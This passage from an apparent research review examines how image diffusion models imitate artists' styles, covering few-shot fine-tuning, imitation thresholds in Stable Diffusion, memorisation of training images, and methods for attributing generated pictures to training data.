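The two methods without training did far worse on the photograph model, so they depend heavily on art in the base model's pretraining data, while the trained add-on does not. The add-on scored lower on Stable Diffusion, which is odd and may reflect settings better suited to the photograph model. When people judged restyled photographs, the add-ons on the two base models did about equally well.

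#### Teaching a style that the model did not know

LoRA could have succeeded by selecting an ability the photograph model somehow already had. Textual inversion can help test this because it can only select existing abilities. When Ren and colleagues tried it with Van Gogh's paintings, it reproduced his style on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but failed on the photograph model. Together with LoRA's success, this suggests that the exemplars taught the model something new, although a failed search for one artist does not prove that the ability was absent.

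A very small change to the weights was enough to learn the style. In the restyling test, an add-on of rank 1 had a CSD score of 0.29 and one of rank 64 had 0.21, although the larger one preserved content better. Hu and colleagues had expected small ranks to fail on tasks too far from pretraining, and even Hokusai's woodblock prints are evidently close enough to photographs for a small rank to work. The model already had features for edges, colours, textures and shading, and the add-on mostly had to combine them in new ways.

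The researchers also adapted the model to 11 works by a living artist, Alan Kenny, with permission, and interviewed the artist. Kenny was surprised by the quality and thought that people who knew the work would recognise it: "They would spot it, and I spot it." The model had picked up the characteristic gradations of landscapes and shapes. But Kenny found the pictures weak in composition, unlike the carefully planned originals. This fits Kamb and Ganguli's theory that models build pictures largely from small patches, though one interview is slight evidence for it.

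#### Paintings and photographs as sources

Ren and colleagues then used the attribution method of Wang and colleagues to look for the training images that had contributed most to each result. The method ranks training images by how similar their features are to those of the output, after tuning the features on cases where the researchers knew the true source. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the five highest-ranked images were all paintings from the exemplar set. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, photographs ranked highest, even though the Matisse picture had vivid colours and organic shapes and the Lichtenstein picture looked like a bold comic. Ren and colleagues explain that the photographs were the source of the scenes depicted in those styles.

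These rankings compare single images, so they do not show how much each set contributed as a whole. There were about 400,000 photographs for every painting, so some photographs are likely to resemble a given output closely, and one can rank first even if the paintings as a group matter more to the style. Conversely, five paintings at the top for Picasso do not mean that the photographs contributed little. The method also measures similarity, and did not test what happens when an image is removed.

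All of the top five images in the Picasso result were paintings, which is still hard to reconcile with roughly equal influence. If all images mattered equally and chance decided the ranking, at least one painting would reach the top five in only about one of every 80,000 outputs.

The experiment's design is better evidence than its rankings of how much the base model and the exemplars each contributed. The base model contributed what it had learned about objects, space and light, and the basic features from which the add-on built the style. The exemplars contributed everything specific to the artist, apart from any art that slipped through the filters. EFF argued that much of what a model learns about an artist's style comes from other people's pictures labelled as imitations. This experiment used essentially no such pictures, and about twenty works were still enough to imitate the style.

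This shows that a model can imitate a style without art in its pretraining data, but art may still contribute when it is present. Stable Diffusion was trained on millions of artworks, and StyleAligned's results suggest that they help it considerably. Ren and colleagues did not leave out the twenty works one at a time, so how much each one influenced the model is also unknown. Their comparison model dates from 2022, and they lacked the computing power to train a photograph-only version of SDXL.

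### Methods that need no training for each artist

By 2026, users could imitate a style on current generators without training on the artist's work. One approach is to predict the LoRA add-on that training would have produced. In *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward*, Duan and Chen (2026) built i2L ("image-to-LoRA"), a network that takes one or more reference images and outputs the add-on's weights in a single pass.

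The predictor needs training only once for each generator. In each step, it receives pictures in one style and predicts an add-on, which the training program inserts into the frozen generator. The program then measures how well the generator denoises another picture in the same style but with a different subject, and adjusts the predictor to reduce the error. Copying the subject of the references therefore does not help. Duan and Chen used about a million such examples, and training took around a week on eight processors. After that, the predictor produces an add-on from a new artist's pictures in one pass, without further training.

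Duan and Chen tested i2L on Z-Image, FLUX.2 and HiDream-O1, three generators from 2025 and 2026, using 1,000 new cases with four reference images each. They measured style by using CLIP to compare the results with a written description of the style. i2L scored 25.5 on Z-Image, 25.6 on FLUX.2 and 21.1 on HiDream-O1. The best of eight earlier methods scored 23.8 but largely ignored the prompts. The comparison favours i2L somewhat, since several of the earlier methods ran on older generators. The style score also cannot distinguish between two artists who fit the same description. The other scores came from automatic predictors of human preference, without new ratings by people.

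The number of reference images made little difference in the example Duan and Chen show. Colours, lines and textures were much the same with very few references as with eight, and adding more mainly made the finer details more consistent.

The other approach does not change the model's weights, but supplies the artist's picture when the model generates an image. *Sissi* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses FLUX-Fill, a version of FLUX that fills in missing parts of pictures. It places the reference image next to a blank area and has the model fill the blank with what the prompt describes. The model has learned to make filled areas match their surroundings, so it tends to continue the style of the reference.

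At each layer, attention computes new features $h$ for the blank area from three sources:

$$h=\alpha_p V_p+\alpha_s V_s+\alpha_o V_o$$

The terms come from the prompt ($p$), the style reference ($s$) and the area itself ($o$). $V$ stands for the features of each source and $\alpha$ for the attention weights. Too much weight on the reference lets its subject leak into the result, while too much on the prompt makes the style fade. Deng and colleagues introduce a rule that shifts weight towards whichever of the two is weaker. Generating a small picture takes about 15 seconds.

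Deng and colleagues compared their method with eight others on 100 reference images. Thirty people rated a sample of the results from 1 to 5, and the new method had the highest average for style, 4.31. The next best was close behind at 4.20, and the worst had 2.79. The test shows that several methods can produce what people consider a good match from one image, without training on it.

A reference image of this kind is part of the model's input, like the prompt, so it affects only the pictures made with it. A training image changes the model's weights and can therefore affect anything the model makes later. Dai and Gifford's removal test would give the reference image an influence of zero because it was never in the training set, even though changing it can change the look of the whole picture. Anyone who searched only the training data for the source of the style would miss the reference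 image.

The distinction is less clear with i2L. The reference images change the weights the generator uses, and the user can save the predicted add-on and share it like any other add-on. But the images are an input to the predictor, which turns them into weights using what it learned from other pictures.

Both approaches rely on earlier training to imitate a style from so few images. The predictor was trained on a million examples of style, and StyleAligned and StyleID worked poorly on a base model trained on almost no art. But being left out of the training data offers an artist limited protection, since someone with a copy of one picture can give it to the model directly. Ren and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their photograph model, and suggested that regulation may also have to address attribution, consent and fair use.

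## Released models: how many images before an artist can be imitated

Most people who imitate an artist with an image generator type the artist's name into the prompt rather than adapt the model. This works well for Van Gogh and badly for most working illustrators, and the obvious explanation is that the training data contain many more images of his work than of theirs. The imitation threshold is the number of training images above which a base model can recognisably imitate an artist or person named in the prompt.

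The direct way to find the threshold for imitating an artist would be to train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of that artist's pictures. In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) estimate that even an efficient search would cost about $10 million. They instead compared different artists within a single trained model. If the model imitates artists with 100 training images badly and those with 1,000 well, the threshold should lie in between.

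### Counting images and scoring imitations

Verma and colleagues chose 400 classical and 400 modern artists from WikiArt, ranging from painters with no pictures in the training data to famous ones. They studied the faces of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians in much the same way.

To count an artist's images, the researchers searched the training captions for the artist's name. A picture captioned with Monet's name may show his garden or a visitor to an exhibition, so they downloaded the pictures and kept only those that CLIP scored as similar enough to the words "an artwork" and that CSD, the style network, scored as similar enough to the artist's works on WikiArt. Across artists and faces, about 60% of the pictures showed what the caption named.

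The result is a count of images, which can differ greatly from the number of works. Monet's total of 95,682 is many times the number of pictures he painted, so most of these images must be reproductions of the same works. A skilful imitation captioned with his name could also pass the filters.

For each artist they generated 1,000 pictures, 200 from each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X". The artist's imitation score is the average CSD score between these pictures and the ten training images that most resemble them. They then sorted the artists by image count and looked for the point at which the scores jump. In its simplest form, such a search tries every way of cutting the sorted list in two and picks the cut $m$ that minimises

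$$\sum_{i\le m}(s_i-\bar s_1)^2+\sum_{i>m}(s_i-\bar s_2)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th artist, and $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ are the average scores before and after the cut. The image count at the cut is the threshold. The algorithm they used can find several jumps, and they took the first. They repeated the search on 1,000 random subsets of the artists and averaged the results.

| Model | Images in the collection | Threshold, classical artists | Threshold, modern artists | Modern threshold as a share of the collection |
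|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Diffusion, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion | 400 million | 416 | 412 | 1 in 1 million |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 304 | 208 | 1 in 11 million |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 302 | 212 | 1 in 11 million |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 330 | 292 | 1 in 20 million |

These figures are less settled than they look, because they have changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version put the threshold for classical artists at 112 images for model versions 1.1 and 1.5 and 185 for version 2.1. For modern artists, the thresholds were 198 and 241. That paper gave an overall range of 200 to 600 images, which excluded most of its own results for art. The current version's range of 200 to 700 covers its results for art, but the upper part of the range comes from celebrities' faces.

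Even if the figure of 200 images is only roughly right, it amounts to about one image in 11.5 million in a collection of 2.3 billion. If every training image contributed equally to every output, as the even-spread view holds, those 200 would together supply less than a ten-millionth of a picture made with the artist's name. A contribution that small could hardly make the difference between a failed imitation and a recognisable one.

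The comparison between collections also counts against the argument that each example matters less as the collection grows. The largest collection is almost fifteen times the size of the smallest, yet the threshold for modern artists is lower, at 292 images rather than 412. If influence were simply diluted, the threshold should rise roughly in proportion to the collection's size. The models differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that larger collections make imitation easier, but it is hard to reconcile with simple dilution.

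### A step or a slope

The threshold may not be a sharp boundary. The method used to estimate it assumes a jump in the scores and looks for the best place to cut the list, so it can return a cut even if the scores rise steadily. In that case, a single cut would fall near the middle of the list. About half of the classical artists have fewer than 304 images, so the estimate for Stable Diffusion 1.1 is close to where a steady rise would have put it. The earlier version of the paper also reported a second jump for these artists, at 391 images, which fits a gradual rise better than a single step.

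A controlled experiment with faces points the same way. Verma and colleagues found ten politicians who had become well known only after the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4 were collected. They mixed between 50 and 800 photographs of one politician with random training pictures to make a set of 10,000, and trained the model on this set once. Averaged over the ten politicians, the imitation score rose as follows:

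| Photographs of the politician | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

They set the bar for successful imitation at 0.26, the average score of the politicians above the threshold in the original model. The fine-tuned models reached it with 250 photographs, close to the 234 that the comparison between politicians had given for version 1.4. They take this as confirmation of their method, but the figure of 250 depends on where they set the bar. The largest rise in score is between 50 and 100 photographs, and a bar of 0.20 or 0.30 would have given a threshold of 200 or 500.

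Because the rise is gradual, an artist with 150 images may already be partly imitable. This matters because Verma and colleagues propose the threshold as a basis for copyright claims, reasoning that a model cannot reproduce a style if its training data contain too few examples. An artist's name begins to work in a prompt at roughly a few hundred images, but the exact figures aren't enough to decide an individual case.

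### What the estimate assumes

Comparing artists who have different numbers of images works only if the artists are otherwise interchangeable. If the model had trained on only 100 images by an artist who has 1,000, that artist would have to score about the same as one who has 100. To test this, Verma and colleagues compared artists whose image counts differed by fewer than ten. The average difference in score was −0.009 for classical artists and −0.001 for modern ones. But positive and negative differences cancel out in an average. If half of the pairs differed by +0.3 and the other half by −0.3, the average would be zero even though the artists were far from interchangeable.

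The method also assumes that only the image count explains the scores, but fame is an obvious alternative explanation. A famous painter has more imitators as well as more images in the collection, and a name that is more likely to appear in the text encoder's training data. In versions 1.1 to 1.5 that encoder comes from CLIP, and the count does not include the images CLIP was trained on.

Some evidence suggests that the encoder matters. Version 2.1 has higher thresholds than version 1.5 despite its larger collection, and it uses OpenCLIP, a separately trained encoder. To check whether the encoder was the reason, Verma and colleagues estimated the threshold for politicians in all five versions from 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder. The estimates were between 234 and 252, compared with 369 for version 2.1. They were this close even though version 1.4 had trained on 2.7 times as many pictures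 as version 1.1, counting repeats. Version 2.1 also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) links the copying of individual pictures to the encoder used in the earlier versions.

The researchers largely avoided the problem of fame in the experiment with new politicians by deciding how many photographs each model received, but they ran no such experiment with artists. Faces are also easier to tell apart than styles. The face classifier made no errors on the reference pictures, while the style classifier was right about 95% of the time and could not separate the Japanese printmakers Kitagawa Utamaro and Tsukioka Yoshitoshi.

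#### Equal contribution

The paper also assumes that every image of a person or of an artist's work contributes equally to what the model learns about them. This applies the even-spread view to one artist's work instead of the whole collection. The researchers doubted this assumption in the earlier version of the paper, because people shown mostly in close-ups were imitated better than people usually shown in groups.

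In the data from Verma and colleagues, the celebrity Cacee Cobb has 706 images, well above the threshold, but the model imitates her poorly. Only six of the images show her alone. Crowded pictures explain about a fifth of the cases where someone has many images but a low score, and Verma and colleagues found no common cause for the rest. Politicians have about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities do, which may be why their threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 is lower, at 284 images against 399 for celebrities. The model therefore seems to learn more about a face from a portrait than from a group photograph. It could likewise learn more about an artist's style from a clean scan of a painting than from a snapshot of it on a gallery wall.

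The 2025 version nevertheless reports that the assumption holds. For each of five politicians, the researchers drew 400 photographs at random from a larger pool, fine-tuned a model on them, and repeated this 20 times. The choice of photographs made little difference to the scores, which averaged between 0.30 and 0.38 for the five politicians, with standard deviations of 0.02 or 0.03.

This test compares large random sets, in which the differences between single images mostly average out. Suppose that only a fraction $p$ of the photographs contributed anything, that those all contributed equally, and that contributions simply added up. For random sets of $n$ photographs, the standard deviation of the total relative to its mean would be

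$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}$$

With $n=400$ and $p=1/3$, this is about 7%, which is within the measured variation of 6% to 10%. The test would therefore have given about the same result if two thirds of the photographs had been useless. A better test would compare sets chosen to differ, such as 400 portraits and 400 group photographs.

#### Aliases and the art expert

Other outliers come from counting errors. Gustav Adolf Mossa, a French painter, has 19 images under his full name and a surprisingly high score, but 15,850 more images have captions that refer to him only as "Mossa". Verma and colleagues report that the people and artists with few images and high scores all had much higher true counts, mostly because of such aliases. An artist who wants to know whether a model could have learned their style would need to search for every form of their name.

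For art, the human judgements came from a single art expert, who rated five generated pictures for each of 20 artists, half of them below the threshold. The expert's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the imitation scores, and the expert's judgement of whether the imitation had succeeded matched the threshold for 19 of the 20 artists. With so few artists, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 75%, and another expert might have judged differently. These results are stronger evidence for the broad pattern, that artists with many images are imitated better, than for any particular number.

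### Why fine-tuning needs far fewer images

If a model's training data includes only five images by an artist, there is almost no chance that prompting it with the artist's name will imitate their style. Yet a user can get a good imitation by fine-tuning a model on five images. Much of the difference comes from how often the model trains on each image.

Stable Diffusion 1.1 probably used the pictures of an artist at the threshold surprisingly few times in training. About a quarter of the pictures had disappeared from the web by the time Verma and colleagues tried to download them, so an artist with 304 counted images probably had around 410 in the original collection. The model trained on about 880 million pictures, counting repeats, which is an average of 0.4 uses per picture in the collection. At that rate, it would have used the artist's pictures about 160 times in total, each time as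 one of 2,048 pictures in a training step. A typical LoRA run on five images uses them 1,000 times in total, with no other images in the step.

In the test with politicians' photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already draw faces, as in any fine-tuning run, but it was trained on each photograph only once, among thousands of unrelated pictures. It needed about as many photographs of a politician as in pretraining, even though they made up one picture in 40 of the training set instead of one in ten million. The number of pictures and how often training repeats them seem to matter much more than their share of the training set.

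The threshold also marks only the point at which the artist's name produces the style. A model may be able to make very similar pictures without connecting them to that name, as textual inversion shows. Captions in a web collection are also inconsistent, while a user who fine-tunes a model can put the same phrase on every picture.

Staying below the threshold therefore protects an artist only from people who do no more than type the artist's name into a prompt. It would not have helped the contemporary artists in Hönig and colleagues' experiment, whose styles the base model could not imitate from their names alone.

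### Copies of single images

Memorisation is the most extreme form of unequal influence, because one training image then determines almost the whole output. It depends more on how often the same picture appears in the training data, whereas reaching the imitation threshold depends on how many different pictures are labelled with the artist's name.

The best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who tested Stable Diffusion's most duplicated training images in 2023 and found 109 near-copies. They were looking for leaks of private information, and counted a picture as copied only if it matched the original almost pixel by pixel. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), Carlini warns lawyers against treating the result as a rate of copying. Carlini considers it wrong to divide by the number of pictures generated, because the team made 500 attempts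 for each training image. Dividing by the number of training images tested gives 0.03%, but this can also mislead, since the strict criterion gives a lower bound and a search aimed at art might have found much more.

Another experiment shows how much the definition of a copy matters. For *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) took 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million attractive training pictures and used them to generate pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used a copy-detection network to find each result's closest match among the 12 million. About 170 results, or 1.9%, had a similarity above 0.5, and many of these reproduced an object or background from the match. This is about sixty times the 0.03% from the other experiment, even though the captions did not come from the most duplicated images. The main reason is probably that this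 team also counted partial copies. They searched less than 1% of the training data, so they may have missed other copies. But the developers had used those 12 million pictures in the final rounds of training, which made copying them more likely.

Each copy came from a training image other than the one whose caption was in the prompt. For example, when a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the results included the same sofa. This is probably because an online shop can show hundreds of different prints above one sofa. The training data would then contain hundreds of pictures that differ only in the print, and a search for exact duplicates would miss them.

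#### Duplicates and captions

*Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that extracting an image from Stable Diffusion succeeds more often when the training data contains more copies of it, and that removing duplicates reduces memorisation.

Captions contribute to copying about as much as duplicates do, according to later work by Somepalli's team described in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). Copying was common in models trained with captions and much rarer in models trained without them. A distinctive caption can lead a model to reproduce one picture, much as an artist's name can lead it to draw on a body of work. Pictures can also be recovered without captions. Carlini and colleagues also recovered 1,280 pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small images, and the survey describes a method that extracts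 pictures from models without captions by training a classifier to take the place of the text.

An average copying rate of 0.03% is little comfort to the owner of a particular picture, because the chance of copying varies widely between images. Stable Diffusion reproduces the training photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, when given her name. For most other training images, the chance of a copy may be close to zero. Someone worried about a particular picture would learn more from how often it appears online and whether it always has the same caption.

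The same reasoning applies to artists. Somepalli and colleagues used the titles and artists of well-known paintings as prompts, and the results ranged from near-copies to new compositions that shared only the painting's style. A painter known mainly for one widely reproduced picture is more at risk of having it copied than a painter with hundreds of less familiar works, whose style is more likely to be imitated.

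#### Newer models

Newer models seem to copy images less exactly, though they do not always copy less. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) examined images that share a fixed layout, which are common in online shops. Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, still reproduced some of these layouts. In another case it no longer produced the full picture that version 1.4 had memorised, but its output still contained recognisable elements, such as a person in a specific pose. The researchers could trace these remnants to their source only because they already knew the layouts from the older model, and a test for complete copies would have missed them.

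The developers of most leading generators do not publish their training data, which makes it hard to tell how much the newest generators have memorised. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* points out that most extraction methods need information about the training data, such as captions or the pictures themselves. Estimating an imitation threshold depends even more on access to the data, because researchers have to search the collection to count an artist's images. Verma and colleagues chose models from 2022 or earlier because the training collections for those models were public, and they do not claim that their thresholds apply to larger or newer models.

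## Tracing outputs back to training images

Data attribution methods try to estimate whose pictures influenced a particular output, which an imitation threshold cannot show. Their estimates are hard to check because nobody knows all the true sources of an ordinary generated picture. Researchers have therefore created cases where they know part of the answer, either by adding chosen images to a model's training or by retraining the model without certain images.

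### Adding known exemplars

*Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* reports the largest test that adds known images to a model's training. The team adapted Stable Diffusion more than 18,000 times with Custom Diffusion, which trains only part of the cross-attention layers. About 7,000 of the adapted models learned an object from one photograph. About 11,000 learned a style, mostly from sets of about seven pictures that users of the portfolio site Behance had grouped as similar. For 255 models, the added images were works by well-known artists such as Cézanne and Botero, with an average of 12 per model. The team then generated over four million pictures with the adapted models, so some of the training images behind each picture were known.

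Next, the team mixed the exemplars with a million random pictures from LAION and ranked them all by similarity to each generated picture. Recall at 10 is the share of a model's exemplars that appear among the ten highest-ranked pictures. A random ranking would give about 0.00001. Unmodified general-purpose image networks such as CLIP and DINO reached 0.17 to 0.23 for styles and 0.19 to 0.55 for objects. A network built to describe artistic style did worse on styles than CLIP and DINO.

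With seven exemplars, a recall of 0.2 means that one or two of them are in the top ten, along with eight or nine other pictures. This is far better than chance, but a poor basis for giving credit. The test counts all the other pictures as errors, though some may be ranked correctly, since the base model could have learned from them in pretraining.

The team also trained networks to match generated pictures with their exemplars, which improved the results. However, the networks seem to have learned largely what a generated version of a picture looks like, and little of the improvement may have come from detecting influence. As a control, the team generated pictures with the unmodified Stable Diffusion, using captions of real pictures, and trained the networks to match each result with the real picture behind its caption. These pairs contained no added influence because the model had not been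 fine-tuned. CLIP's average recall over objects and styles rose from 0.271 to 0.363 with the pairs from adapted models and to 0.359 with the control pairs. For DINO, the control pairs produced a little over half as much improvement as the pairs from adapted models.

The test also predicts less well how networks perform with larger training sets. The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 unrelated photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and then tried to find those photographs from the generated pictures. With 10 or 100 photographs, networks that had done well on the main test usually did well on this task too, but with 1,000 the two results were less closely related.

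This is probably because all the exemplars of a style influence every picture in that style, while most of 1,000 unrelated photographs have little influence on a generated bus. The scoring still counts all 1,000 as its sources. A method that correctly picked out the 20 photographs of buses would therefore find only 2% of the set, and would score much worse than one that merely recognised the typical look of MS-COCO photographs. Pretraining resembles the 1,000 unrelated photographs more than it resembles seven pictures in one style, so success on the main test is weak evidence that a method can trace outputs to pretraining images.

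### Turning similarity into shares

A ranking shows which images come first but not how much each one contributed. To get percentages, the team converted the similarity $s_i$ between each training image and the output into a share:

$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The shares add up to one, and the temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly a difference in similarity affects them. Suppose one training image has a similarity of 0.8 to the output and another has 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the closer image gets 1.65 times the other's share. At 0.05, with the same images and model, it gets about 22,000 times the other's share.

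At a temperature of 1, the formula produces near-equal shares. Similarities can only lie between −1 and 1, so even a perfect match could get at most 7.4 times the share of a complete opposite. No image out of a million got more than 0.0003% at this temperature, but that isn't strong support for the even-spread view.

The team therefore calibrated the scores against the known exemplars, fitting the temperature and a cut-off that sets the smallest shares to zero. The resulting scores were concentrated, but the fitting target built this in by dividing all the influence equally among the exemplars and giving none to other images. That target is reasonable for estimating what fine-tuning changed, but it leaves out everything the model learned in pretraining.

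For ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures, the calibrated scores varied with the subject. Similar images had fairly even scores when the collection contained many of them, such as paintings of the Last Supper, but scores dropped sharply after the matching images when the generated picture was a near-copy. These differences are plausible, and the same temperature produced both patterns, although the percentages do not measure influence.

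### Unlearning an output

Removing images and retraining gives a more direct answer, but there are far too many possible sets of images to try them all. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) choose a promising set. They make the model slightly worse at denoising the generated picture, then check which training images it also denoises worse.

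For a model with weights $\theta$ and $N$ training images, one step of unlearning the generated picture $\hat z$ is

$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}\,F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat z,\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the usual training loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how much the rest of the training data constrains each weight. Multiplying by its inverse limits changes that would harm the model's other abilities. The score of a training image $z$ is the resulting rise in its loss, $L(z,\theta')-L(z,\theta)$. Wang and colleagues change only the parts of cross-attention that receive text, as in Custom Diffusion.

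It may seem odd to unlearn the output when the aim is to find the effect of the training images. For a small step, though, the score is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat z,\theta)$$

which stays the same if $z$ and $\hat z$ change places. Unlearning the output and checking a training image therefore gives roughly the same score as unlearning the training image and checking the output. One unlearning run is enough to score every training image. The expression closely resembles an influence function.

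Wang and colleagues tested the method on a diffusion model trained from scratch on 118,287 MS-COCO photographs. They generated 110 pictures. For each one, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images with the highest scores and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. They did the same for a dozen other attribution methods. The table shows how much higher the new models' squared error was when denoising the generated picture, in thousandths.

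| How the removed images were chosen | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| By similarity, using DINO | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| By unlearning | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

Removing 4,000 random images did no more damage than removing 500, so the 3.5 probably reflects only ordinary variation between training runs. If all images influenced a picture equally, removing 4,000 selected images would have done no more damage than removing 4,000 random ones. It did far more, which is direct evidence that images have unequal influence in a model trained from scratch.

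The table also suggests that influence was concentrated in the top-ranked images, though not confined to a handful. With 3.5 subtracted, removing the top 500, 1,000 and 4,000 images raised the error by 2.1, 3.2 and 6.3. The top 500, an eighth of the top 4,000, accounted for a third of the effect. Per image, they mattered about four times as much as the images ranked from 1,001 to 4,000, but those lower-ranked images still mattered as a group.

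The pictures changed only moderately. Diffusion models trained separately on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same starting noise, so the old and new outputs can be compared. Their average CLIP similarity was 0.79 after random removal, 0.73 after removing the top 500 and 0.64 after removing the top 4,000. Influence was very unequal, but most of the pictures did not depend on a few training images.

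These figures may understate how concentrated influence is, because an imperfect ranking leaves some of the most influential images in the training set. MS-COCO also contains many photographs of the same kinds of scene, such as buses and skiers, which can replace one another, while images in an unusual style have fewer substitutes.

Protecting the model's other abilities was essential. When Wang and colleagues left out the Fisher matrix, removing the highest-ranked images did no more damage than removing random ones. They also tested the full method on 20 of the models adapted to known exemplars, where it did about as well as the specially trained networks on objects and much better on styles. They think a similarity search sometimes confuses pictures of the same subject with pictures in the same style, while unlearning uses the model itself.

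### Speed, and the step up to billions of images

Unlearning takes 2.28 hours for each generated image on the MS-COCO model, mostly because the program has to measure the loss on every training image. At the same speed per training image, one processor would need more than four years for each generated image if the model had been trained on two billion images.

In November 2025, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues published *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, which used the slow method to train a much faster approximation. They generated 5,000 pictures, took the 10,000 training images most similar to each one, and ranked these with an improved form of unlearning. They then trained a small network to turn pictures and captions into vectors, so that higher-ranked training images would have vectors closer to the generated picture's. Finding the highest-ranked images now takes 18.7 milliseconds,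 about 440,000 times faster than before, while generating the picture takes 21.5 seconds.

The fast version is somewhat less accurate than improved unlearning. In retraining tests, removing the images it chose had roughly 75% to 80% of the effect of removing those chosen by improved unlearning, after subtracting the effect of random removal. When the researchers removed 500 images, a similarity search with the same type of features, but without the extra training, achieved about 60% of the effect of improved unlearning.

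Wang and colleagues also trained a fast version for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied it to pictures users had generated. Retraining Stable Diffusion was too expensive, so they could only check whether the fast version's rankings matched the slow one's. Nobody has tested either method by removing images from a billion-image collection and training again. The retraining tests used a collection about 17,000 times smaller than the one used to train the first Stable Diffusion models.

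Their search also assumed that most training images hardly matter. For each output, they considered only the nearest 100,000 of 400 million training images (0.025%). An image that influences an output without resembling it would probably be left out of the ranking. The assumption may well be right, but these results cannot confirm it.

Visual features were more useful than captions for predicting the slow method's rankings for the MS-COCO model, but captions were indispensable for Stable Diffusion. If the slow method is right, the words attached to a picture are strongly related to which outputs it influences, as one would expect if an artist's name works by linking a style to a word.

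In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) estimate how removing a training image would alter the model's denoising around the generated picture. Earlier methods mostly estimate the image's effect on the loss, which can change without the output changing. In retraining tests, the new method outperformed unlearning on two of three collections. The largest of the three was again MS-COCO. They also trained a version that takes milliseconds and keeps most of the accuracy.

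Both fast methods learn from rankings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can lose information about how concentrated the influence is. The ranking would be the same whether the top image had a thousand times the influence of the tenth or barely more. The methods quick enough for everyday use are therefore the least able to test the view that influence is spread evenly.

### Removing a whole style

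For an artist's whole body of work, adding up the scores of single images can give the wrong answer, as the toy model showed. Leave-one-group-out retraining avoids this by training one model on everything and another on everything except the group in question. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, define the influence of group $k$ on a picture $x$ with prompt $c$ as

$$I_k(x,c)=\text{ELBO}(x\mid c;\theta)-\text{ELBO}(x\mid c;\theta_{-k})$$

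where $\theta$ is the full model and $\theta_{-k}$ the model trained without the group. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a standard estimate of how probable a model considers a picture, calculated from how well it denoises that picture. A positive $I_k$ means that the full model accounts for the picture better than the model without the group.

This requires an extra training run for every group. GUDA replaces each run with a shorter one that makes the full model unlearn the group. To remove a style called Abstractionism, for example, the program takes a picture of a dog in that style and a prompt $c_f$ that describes it. It also writes a prompt $c_a$ for a dog in one of the remaining styles, preferably a similar one. Training then minimises

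$$\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c_f)-\varepsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,c_a)\rVert^2$$

so that the new model $\theta'$ responds to the description of Abstractionism as the full model responds to the other style. A second term keeps its responses to the remaining styles close to those of the full model.

Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles, including Crayon, Cubism and Crypto Punks, with 400 pictures each. To limit the amount of retraining, they left out one style at a time for only 16 of the styles. They generated 320 pictures from prompts that described the styles without naming them, and ranked the 16 styles by their influence on each picture. The table shows how closely the results of three other methods matched those from retraining.

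| Method | Same top style | Average overlap of the top three | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 41% | 9 hours |
| Similarity, using CLIP | 33.8% | 29% | under a minute |
| Unlearning the output, scores added up by style | 4.7% | 25% | 159 hours |
| Guessing | 6.3% | 19% | none |

Retraining took 46 hours. GUDA was clearly the best of the three methods, but its top style differed from the one found by retraining for more than half of the pictures. Ranking styles by visual similarity gave the same top style as retraining only a third of the time, so resemblance is not proof of influence.

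The result for unlearning the output is slightly below chance, partly because Murata and colleagues adapted the method to score only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style. Combining image-level scores worked nearly as well as GUDA in another experiment, in which they trained models from scratch on ten classes of small photographs. Averaging the scores of single images identified the same top class as retraining in 71.6% of cases, compared with 72.7% for GUDA.

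Retraining is itself an imperfect reference. Murata and colleagues, for each style, trained only one model without it, so it is unclear how often a second run would have produced the same top style. For the small photographs, replacing the ELBO with a more exact estimate of probability gave the same top class in only 68% of cases.

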